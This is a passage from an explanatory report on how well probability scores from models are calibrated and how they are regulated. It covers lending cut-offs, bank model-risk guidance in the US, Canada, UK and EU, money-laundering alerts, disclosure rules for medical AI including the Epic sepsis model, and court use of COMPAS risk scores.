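The mathematics result somewhat overstates overconfidence, because choosing the problems to which a model gives a high probability of success tends to select those where that probability is too high. Overconfidence is also not universal, since the study of AI agents found Anthropic's model close to calibrated when the evidence was not buried.

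Badly calibrated confidence scores can still rank answers usefully. The mathematics model solved 4 of the 17 problems where its stated confidence was at least 75%, but only 5 of the other 70. A hospital that wants to send its least certain cases to a doctor needs a good ranking. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a system that assigns probabilities to fixed options. Jev was much better calibrated on the examination questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.3 points against 14.6. But when each system kept only the half of its answers with the highest confidence, both were right about 94% of the time.

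Sometimes stated confidence also fails to rank cases by how uncertain they are. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that models reported nearly the same confidence in their leading diagnosis for every case, including those on which the dermatologists were unsure. A rule that referred low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed the cases that left the dermatologists unsure.

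Recalibration can help with language models too. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured confidence using the probabilities that models assign to the answer letters. One model, Qwen, was more than 99% confident on over two-thirds of the English questions and got about a third of those wrong. Temperature scaling, which lowers overconfident probabilities by dividing all the log-probabilities by one number, removed most of the calibration error. But after scaling, another model, Jais, gave most of its answers a confidence close to that of a random guess, which is calibrated but doesn't help users choose between them.

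None of these figures applies directly to a bank or a hospital, because calibration varies with the task. An organisation that wants to act on a language model's stated confidence has to compare it with outcomes from its own cases.

### Choosing the cut-off

A calibrated probability still does not say what to do. That depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes, approving someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid. Suppose the lender gains €300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €1,700 on one that defaults. With a default probability of p, it expects to make money if

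(1 − p) × 300 > p × 1,700

which is true when p is below 300 / (300 + 1,700), or 15%. At a score of 16.8%, the lender expects to lose €36 on the loan. At the observed rate of 12%, it would gain €60.

The same sums for the whole pilot show how much each error costs:

| Scores used with the 15% cut-off | Result for the 4,000 applicants |
|---|---|
| Original scores | €390,000 |
| Scores corrected by Platt scaling | €466,000 |
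| 11.6% for everyone | €274,000 |

The lender earns more with the original scores, even though they are miscalibrated, than with calibrated scores that give every applicant the same score. Correcting the original scores adds €76,000 to the lender's earnings, all of it from applicants it had refused by mistake.

Doctors can reason in the same way. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues describe a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with a cut-off of 10% for more extensive surgery. That cut-off implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating unnecessarily. Clinicians in different countries suggested cut-offs from 5% to 40%, a disagreement about values far larger than the errors in most models. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues warn against choosing a cut-off that maximises a statistical measure, because such measures contain hidden assumptions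 about how bad each kind of error is. When they recalibrated the tumour model, its probabilities improved but some common measures of correct classification got worse.

The lender's calculation also leaves out the applicant's loss when the lender wrongly refuses a loan. If the lender or a regulator valued that loss at €100, the cut-off would rise to 400 / 2,100, or 19%, and the applicant would have got the loan even with the uncorrected score. Repayment data can't determine whether €100 is the right figure. The lender's log records a cut-off of 15% under credit policy version 8. Unless that policy lists the gains and losses behind the cut-off, nobody can check whether 15% still follows from them.

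## What do bank supervisors ask about a model's uncertainty?

If the lender is a bank, its supervisor can ask for the calculation behind the 15% cut-off and the results of the pilot. From 2011, US supervisors also expected banks to show that they understood and allowed for their models' uncertainty. The guidance that replaced those expectations in April 2026 mentions uncertainty once and does not bind banks. EU capital rules are stricter, because a bank with weaker evidence for its estimates must hold more capital.

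### Managing model risk

Model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or that people misuse. Banks manage it with five main practices.

| Practice | What it would involve for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Inventory | List version 2.3 with its purpose, owner and known limits |
| Validation | Test, normally before first use, whether the design and data suit lending decisions |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare the predicted 16.8% with the 12% who defaulted |
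| Monitoring | Repeat the checks as applicants and the economy change |
| Effective challenge | Have independent experts question the model, with enough influence to get it changed |

An analyst who reports the gap between 16.8% and 12% but cannot get anyone to act on it does not provide effective challenge.

### What US supervisors expected from 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. The guidance, usually called SR 11-7, set the US approach for 15 years. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis and banks' earlier reliance on models that underestimated how many losses could occur together.

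Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should measure a model's uncertainty where possible, for example with a confidence interval, and can report a range to avoid false precision. For applicants with scores of 16.8%, the lender's credit committee would see "10% to 14%" instead of "12%". Where measurement is impossible, the bank can describe the uncertainty in words, rely less on the model or make its output more cautious. It has to justify that caution, because an extreme value from a badly estimated distribution may not be cautious, and staff may start to ignore figures they know are padded.

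The guidance also covers back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Under the guidance, a bank should use several tests, because some check how well a model ranks cases and others check its absolute accuracy. The bank should also track early signs of trouble, such as a missed first payment on a loan, because a long-term forecast takes years to test.

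Supervisors also expect a bank to log every change to a model's code and to analyse overrides, cases where staff reject the model's output. If overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew the 2011 guidance. Its replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026, SR 26-2), keeps the main practices but describes them much more briefly.

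| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Show that the bank understands it and allows for it | One remark, about using a model beyond its intended purpose |
| Results outside the bank's own limits | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment is warranted | The same steps may be warranted |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
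| Validators | Generally people who did not build the model and do not use it | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate", with no stated level of detail |
| Overrides | Analyse the reasons and results | Not mentioned |
| Models from vendors | Obtain evidence, test results and stated limits from the vendor | Understand, validate and monitor the model, even if the vendor withholds code or data |

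The new text lets the lender choose its own limits. If the lender set the limit at five percentage points, the 4.8-point gap in the pilot would not count as a problem.

The loan formula might also fall outside the guidance. The 2011 definition covered any quantitative method that used statistical theory to produce estimates, but the new one covers only "complex" methods and excludes simple arithmetic. A lender could argue that adding four numbers is simple arithmetic, while a supervisor could reply that choosing the weights took statistical analysis. The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency withdrew its separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time.

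SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone", meaning that departing from the guidance will not by itself lead to criticism. Under a footnote to the guidance, the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A supervisor who learned that the lender had ignored its pilot would therefore have to show that ignoring it was unsafe or illegal.

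### Generative and agentic AI

The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents ("agentic AI"), which the agencies describe as new and changing fast. They leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its general risk management. SR 26-2 would therefore not cover a language model's estimate of an applicant's chance of default, even though such models are often overconfident.

The OCC said that the agencies would request information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. No public sign of that request had appeared by early December 2026.

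PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that US regulators were raising AI in routine bank examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that supervisors were asking about Chinese-developed technology, AI agents in cyber defence and control over increasingly autonomous systems. These questions concern security and control more than whether a model's probabilities are right.

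State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group issued questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

The OCC (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", after a recent executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and covers uses such as credit decisions. Examiners may judge a system's risk by the consequences of failure and by how much it can do without human oversight. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal text.

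Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, describes monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and adapting the usual checks to systems that can give different answers to the same request. Examiners now have more detailed questions about these systems, but the framework creates no requirements for banks to meet.

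### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has kept AI under its general rules for models. *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers federally regulated banks and insurers of every size, in proportion to their risk. OSFI expects reviewers to be independent of a model's developers, and monitoring to include thresholds that show when performance has become unacceptable.

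OSFI is more specific than US supervisors about provenance. It expects developers to be able to trace the data used to build a model back to its source. For each model with more than negligible risk, the inventory should record the version, launch date, data sources, approved uses, limitations, reviewer, approver and next review date. For the refused loan, the inventory would show who approved version 2.3, but neither it nor the AI Act's technical documentation would show whose missed payment the model counted.

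OSFI accepts in its guideline that some uncertainty will remain after every check. A bank can respond by limiting how it uses the model, making the model more conservative or setting aside capital. OSFI does not specify how much conservatism or capital is enough.

The UK's principles, set out in the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) *SS1/23* (2023), cover fewer banks. They apply to firms with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models. KYE Protocol's *PRA SS1/23 — Model Risk Management Principles for Banks*, a software vendor's summary, lists the five subjects as classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The last includes adjusting a model's output to allow for its known weaknesses. The principles took effect on 17 May 2024, and the PRA expects firms to assess themselves against them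 at least once a year. Since April 2026, these banks have also had to assess their stress-testing models, which estimate losses in a crisis, against the principles, according to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*.

### When uncertainty raises a capital requirement

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses. With their supervisor's permission, EU banks can calculate part of their capital requirement from their own estimates of default risk. Article 179 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires them to add to these estimates a margin of conservatism that reflects the expected range of estimation errors. The margin must be larger when the data and methods are worse.

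Guidelines from the European Banking Authority divide the margin into three parts, which the bank adds together. One covers weaknesses in data and methods, another covers changes such as looser lending standards, and the third covers general estimation error.

Suppose that an EU bank has only general estimation error to cover and chooses a margin of one standard error. (The article does not fix that amount.) Its best estimate of the default rate is 12%, as in the pilot. The bank then puts the higher figure into the regulation's formula for consumer loans, which sets capital to cover losses beyond the expected ones in an exceptionally bad year. If the bank loses half the balance when a borrower defaults, the formula gives these results:

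| Evidence for the 12% estimate | Standard error | Estimate with margin | Capital per €1 million of loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin, for comparison | – | 12.0% | €72,000 |
| 1,000 borrowers | 1.0 point | 13.0% | €74,000 |
| 100 borrowers | 3.2 points | 15.2% | €79,000 |

The bank with less evidence has to hold €5,000 more per million, although both banks observed the same default rate. The margin also raises the expected loss from €60,000 to €65,000 with 1,000 borrowers and to €76,000 with 100. If a bank has not set aside enough money for expected losses, it must deduct the shortfall from its capital. The rule gives banks a financial reason to collect better data, which can reduce the margin.

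The padded estimate is deliberately too high, so it is not calibrated. It can also change a lending decision if the bank uses it to make one. An applicant with a best estimate of 12% is below the 15% cut-off, but the padded estimate of 15.2% puts the same applicant above it. The log should therefore show which estimate the bank compared with the cut-off.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also use models to look for money laundering, which disguises criminal proceeds as lawful income. The software applies rules, such as flagging repeated cash deposits just below a reporting limit, or gives each account a risk score. If an account triggers a rule or its score passes a cut-off, the software raises an alert. An analyst then closes the alert or investigates further, and the bank decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the authorities.

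A bank can tune the cut-off by examining cases on both sides of it. Suppose 10,000 accounts have scores just below the cut-off, and analysts examine a random 200 and find two they would have reported. That suggests about 100 missed cases among the 10,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 357. The bank can lower the cut-off and pay analysts to review more alerts, or leave it and accept that it may be missing many suspicious accounts.

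Even a large sample would not show how many of the accounts belonged to launderers, because the analysts recorded what they would have reported, not who had committed a crime. The bank seldom learns whether a report led to an investigation, and a conviction may take years. Criminals who never trigger an alert may never appear in the data. A score calibrated against analysts' decisions can therefore give little information about the chance of laundering. A model trained on those decisions also reproduces the analysts' mistakes.

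The loan pilot did not have this problem, because the lender could wait and see who repaid. Even if a bank examined a random sample of all its accounts, it would still have only analysts' opinions about which ones involved laundering. Rates of "false" alerts need the same caution, because an analyst may have closed an alert that did concern a launderer.

Records of closed alerts are important evidence about how a system works. Without them, a later reviewer cannot tell whether analysts examined an alert properly or closed it in seconds. The rules on keeping these records differ. US banks must keep a filed report and its supporting documents for five years, but in October 2025 the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, and the banking agencies told banks that they did not have to document a decision not to report. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027,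 requires banks to keep a record of their assessment whether or not they file a report.

US supervisors have also withdrawn guidance on these models. In 2021 they issued a joint statement on applying model risk guidance to money-laundering controls and, as Banking Exchange's *Regulators Reviewing Money-Laundering, Artificial Intelligence Rules* reported, asked banks how they did this. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the agencies withdrew the statement in April 2026 without replacing it. SR 26-2 still covers scoring models that meet its definition of a model, but it excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that flags cash deposits above a set amount would probably fall outside SR 26-2, even if the bank had never checked what the rule missed.

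### Flexible principles or fixed requirements?

The US agencies favor flexibility, arguing that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, so a practice that works at one may not suit another. Orrick reports complaints that examiners and banks had applied the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. In its *Backgrounder*, Canada's supervisor, OSFI, also defends principles that prohibit no particular kind of model.

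Fast-changing technology is another reason for flexibility. Stanley (2026) reports in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators think AI is moving too quickly for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must still deal with the risks. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use for AI.

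Critics accept that the old guidance fitted language models poorly. The opinion article in American Banker objects that the agencies removed it for those systems without replacing it. It warns that a bank can have a committee, a policy and a list of approved tools, yet no evidence that anyone follows the policy and no named person responsible for each AI agent. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to act. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticise banks.

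The case for giving banks flexibility is strongest for the choice of test, because no single measure of calibration suits every model. The case for letting a bank decide whether a known error matters is weaker. A rule can make capital requirements respond to uncertainty and still leave much of the calculation to the bank, as the EU's margin of conservatism does.

But neither approach protects the refused applicant much. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and supervisors worry most about banks that underestimate their losses, whereas this lender's model overestimates them. Because of its inflated scores, the lender loses some profit and the applicant is refused a loan, but the bank is no less safe, so a supervisor would find it hard to call the scores an unsafe practice.

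## What must be disclosed about uncertainty in medical AI?

Hospitals also use risk models, often within their patient-record software. No general US rule requires developers to publish how closely these models' probabilities match outcomes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, recommends that developers report performance and uncertainty, but its recommendations are not binding. From January 2025 until 28 December 2026, a federal rule requires makers of certified record software to describe the predictive tools they supply, including how well those tools perform.

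A hypothetical tool reads a patient's record and estimates the chance that the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It alerts staff when the estimate reaches 20%. The developer's disclosure duties depend first on whether the tool counts as a medical device.

### Which tools the FDA reviews

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions, one of which is that it does not analyse medical images. The fourth is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

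The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that replaced a 2022 version in January. Since 2022, the agency has recommended that labelling describe the software's method, data and clinical testing in plain language. The new version is more lenient, and the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

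The fourth condition rewards disclosure because a developer that explains its tool well may avoid FDA review. But a sepsis tool could meet the condition and still overstate every patient's risk, just as the loan model overstated risk despite its simple formula.

The sepsis tool would probably need review anyway, since the 2022 guidance treated software that warns of conditions such as sepsis as a device. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on hospital AI, points out that many other tools inside record software do not need review.

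### What the FDA asks about performance

Three guidance documents cover most of what a developer would need to know.

| Guidance | Status | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled device software | Draft of January 2025, still a draft on 2 October 2026 | Report performance with confidence intervals, overall and for patient groups; describe data, results and limits in the labelling |
| Clinical decision support | Final, January 2026 | Let professionals review the basis of each recommendation |
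| Planned changes to AI devices | Final, August 2025 | Describe future changes in advance, and how the developer will test them |

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is the most relevant to uncertainty. The 67-page draft covers a device's whole life, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells adds in *AI as health care* that developers should test performance across representative populations and watch for drift after sale. An earlier FDA priority list put the draft on its lower tier, but it has since moved up. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finalise it within its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027.

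A confidence interval describes only part of a medical AI tool's uncertainty. Suppose the sepsis tool detected 80% of 1,000 sepsis cases in a test, which gives a 95% interval from about 77% to 83%. That interval doesn't account for how the detection rate might differ at a hospital with different patients, or show whether a score of 30% means a 30% chance of sepsis. A developer could report a narrow interval for the detection rate without disclosing how well the scores are calibrated.

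The FDA guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a developer can get approval for future changes to a device as part of its first application to sell it. For the sepsis tool, such a plan might let the developer recalibrate the scores for each hospital without a new application, provided that the new scores pass a stated test on patients whose outcomes were not used for the recalibration. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a provider may hesitate to correct an older system because the change could end the system's exemption.

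None of this guidance is law. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The agency can still refuse a device whose evidence is too weak, so developers have reason to follow its advice. The FDA withdrew part of that advice, its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, on 7 January 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

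Regulation of generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking views on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor reports that draft guidance is among the agency's priorities for the coming year.

### What EU device law adds

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding and comes closer to a duty to disclose uncertainty. Annex I requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their purpose and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. For a tool that produces probabilities, those limits would most naturally include the gap between predicted and observed risk. But the regulation doesn't specify a measure, and a manufacturer could argue that reporting a detection rate is enough.

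A device's risk class determines who gets to see the evidence. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if wrong decisions could cause serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III devices and implants. The maker of the sepsis tool therefore has a reason to argue for class IIb instead of class III. The AI Act's duties on accuracy and logging will also apply to medical devices from August 2028.

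### The label inside the record software

A US rule known as HTI-1 was meant to help hospitals decide whether to switch on an AI tool once it reaches the market. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for health record software, issued the rule. The programme is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

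HTI-1 listed 31 "source attributes" that certified software had to make available for each predictive tool supplied with it. Examples in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) include who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether it used demographic data. Other attributes covered known risks, validation, performance and plans for monitoring. The software had to give users direct access to all this in plain language. People often called this disclosure a model card or a nutrition label.

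The label had weaknesses as a guide to uncertainty. HTI-1 called for measures of validity but did not specify calibration, so the sepsis tool's developer could have filled in the performance fields with a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk. ONC also dropped a proposal that software should clearly show when attributes from other companies were unavailable, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. An empty entry could mean several things, as could the blank reviewer field in the loan log.

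HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the health department's HTI-5 proposal to remove the label, appeared on 29 December 2025, one year after the HTI-1 deadline. It would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. ONC's final rule of the same name (2026) came out in October. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removes 14 criteria and revises seven. The revisions delete the source attributes for predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, lists 28 December 2026 as the effective date for the main changes. Hospitals that want copies of their vendors' labels should save them before then.

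### A sepsis model tested in Michigan

The best-known case for publishing such information concerns a sepsis model from Epic, a leading US supplier of hospital record software. Hundreds of hospitals had the model, but the FDA had not reviewed it and little independent evidence about it was public. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

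Epic's sepsis model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays at the cut-off examined. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed another 1,709 cases, giving it a sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) of 33%. It scored 0.63 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. Its calibration was also poor. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it.

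Later tests gave the sepsis model little support. Ostermayer and colleagues (2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% in two county emergency departments. Kamran and colleagues (2024) returned to Michigan and used 77,582 hospital stays to study how the model's performance depended on when it made its predictions. The ranking score was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. The model apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. A developer could therefore publish an accurate performance figure and still mislead a hospital that expected an early warning.

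Epic released a new version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. That may improve the fit, but once each hospital has its own trained version, the supplier's national performance figure no longer describes the model that any one of them uses. These studies are also several years old and do not show how well current versions perform.

### One score, two hospitals

A tool's scores can be misleading at a new hospital even if nobody made a mistake in building it. Suppose the hypothetical sepsis tool is calibrated at Hospital A, where 10% of patients have sepsis, and Hospital B buys it, though only 2% of its patients have sepsis. The table covers all patients to whom the tool gives a score of 30%.

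| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 | 200 |
| Score of 30%, with sepsis | 300 | 60 |
| Score of 30%, without sepsis | 700 | 762 |
| Observed rate at that score | 30% | 7.3% |

At both hospitals, 30% of patients with sepsis get this score, and so do about 7.8% of patients without it. But sepsis is much rarer at B, so most of its high scores are false alarms. To find one case among patients with this score, staff must assess about three people at A and 14 at B. The true risk for these patients at B is well below the 20% cut-off, but the tool will raise an alert for all 822 of them.

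The tool ranks patients equally well at both hospitals and detects the same share of cases. A label giving only those figures would be correct at hospital B but hide the problem.

B could correct the scores if it knew the disease rate at A. The odds of sepsis are 1 to 9 at A and 1 to 49 at B, so the correction adds ln(9/49), or about −1.7, to every log-odds, which lowers a score of 30% to 7.3%. A developer makes this correction possible by disclosing the disease rate in its test data.

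The correction is right only if sepsis produces the same pattern of scores at both hospitals. Hospital B might have less sepsis because its patients are younger, and the tool might already account for age. In that case, the original scores could be accurate and the correction would make them less accurate. B can find out only from its own patients' outcomes, but it would not need many. If the true rate is 7.3%, the outcomes of 100 patients with this score would typically give a 95% interval from about 2% to 13%, far below 30%.

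### What developers and researchers publish

The main public evidence about an FDA-reviewed device is a short summary of the FDA's decision. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on how much they disclosed. The average was 3.3 points out of 17, and more than half of the summaries gave no performance figure, and so no evidence of calibration. Wu and colleagues (2021) found that the summaries of 93 out of 130 devices reported no test at more than one site, the kind most likely to expose a problem like Hospital B's. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, so these counts measure what a hospital can learn, not how well developers tested their devices.

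TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Collins and colleagues published in 2024, sets out what a study of a prediction model should report. This includes the model's calibration and how well it ranks patients by risk, with confidence intervals and results for important groups of patients.

Earlier reviews found large gaps in reporting. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 studies of machine-learning models against the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI. The typical study met 39% of the items that applied to it, and only about 6% fully reported the model's predictive performance. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) found that 56 of 71 studies (79%) did not address calibration. Both reviews predate TRIPOD+AI, so they cannot show whether it has improved reporting, but the 2026 review of heart-surgery models suggests that calibration is still the measure researchers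 omit most often.

### Audit trails at the bedside

Suppose the sepsis tool gives a patient a score of 30%, a nurse dismisses the alert, and the patient becomes seriously ill. An investigator would want the score, the inputs, the version of the tool and the reason for the dismissal. US rules on electronic health records do not clearly require a hospital to keep all four.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. It does not specify what the record must contain. Because the rule is meant to protect the data, a typical log shows who opened a patient's file and when. Hospitals must keep the documentation required by the rule for six years, but the rule does not state that this includes every access log.

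An FDA rule, 21 CFR Part 11, sets more exact requirements for tracking changes. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of every operator entry or action that creates, alters or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the trail must be kept as long as the record. But Part 11 covers records that FDA rules require, such as those behind a clinical trial of the sepsis tool, and does not generally cover the hospital's ordinary patient files. Its audit trails also record operators' actions, not the calculation inside a model.

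Certification also covers audit logs. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the HTI-5 proposal would have removed the criterion for audit reports. Pennic reports that the final rule kept the programme's foundational privacy and security requirements, the group that includes audit reports. These reports help a hospital establish who viewed or changed a file, but to reconstruct an alert, the hospital has to specify the extra fields itself.

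A pilot in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, shows why the record of human review matters. The pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. *Nonalgorithmic* describes documents that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software did not. Those 22 were not necessarily all software errors, since the software may have been designed to pass doubtful cases to people. Without both approval rates, nobody outside the pilot could have asked how many were errors.

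### Is disclosure worth the work?

ONC argues for removing the labels on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, that the work they required discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule already cover the safety of algorithms. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* that the agency also cited a lack of evidence that the labels were clinically useful. Developers had complained about the workload for years. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several changes in the final rule, though its first statement did not mention the labels.

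The argument that clinicians won't use the labels is strong. A doctor on a night shift will not read 31 entries about a sepsis alert, and showing doctors a model's uncertainty does not guarantee that they will use it well. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the labels, some because the real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and monitor their safety. These teams need to know the disease rate in the test data, even if nobody at the bedside does. ONC also proposed ending the labels after only a year, which was little time to show that they helped.

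The other protections are weaker than ONC suggests. Many tools do not undergo FDA review. The rule against discrimination requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race or sex, and the label let hospitals look that up. Nelson Mullins (2025), another law firm, described the requirements as narrow but among the only federal transparency rules for AI in health care.

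The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but that figure covers the whole rule and does not show how much the labels cost. Some of that cost will also return in another form. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and ask for them again after every update, so a developer that once wrote one standard label may have to answer a different questionnaire from each customer. Large hospitals can insist on answers, but small ones, which are least able to test a tool themselves, may not get them.

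A shorter label would meet much of the objection. For the sepsis tool, the label could give the disease rate and number of cases in the test data, the calibration results at each test site, and how long before diagnosis the alerts arrived. A competent developer already has these figures, so the extra work would mainly be publishing them and keeping them current. Hospital B would still have to check the scores against its own patients, but before switching the tool on, it would know that 30% was probably too high.

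## How do courts treat probabilities produced by software?

A judge setting bail or a sentence may see a score for the defendant's risk of reoffending. A jury may hear a number for how strongly a DNA sample points to the defendant, or see a record produced entirely by a computer. Courts in the United States and Britain accept all of these, often without evidence that the software is accurate under the conditions of the case. To challenge the output, a defendant usually needs records that the prosecution or a software company holds.

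### Risk scores and the Loomis warnings

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and an interview. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge mentioned that rating when he refused probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

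Loomis appealed, partly because the developer kept the program's weights secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts behind the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Judges may consider such scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any sentencing report that includes them must also warn the judge that:

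- the developer has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs its inputs
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin
- the developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

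The fourth warning concerns the same problem as the hospital's purchase of a sepsis tool tested on different patients. The warnings contain no figures, so a judge who learns that a score may be wrong for Wisconsin still does not know whether it is too high or too low, or by how much.

### Why both sides were right about COMPAS

Two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). Its reporters had compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years.

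| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

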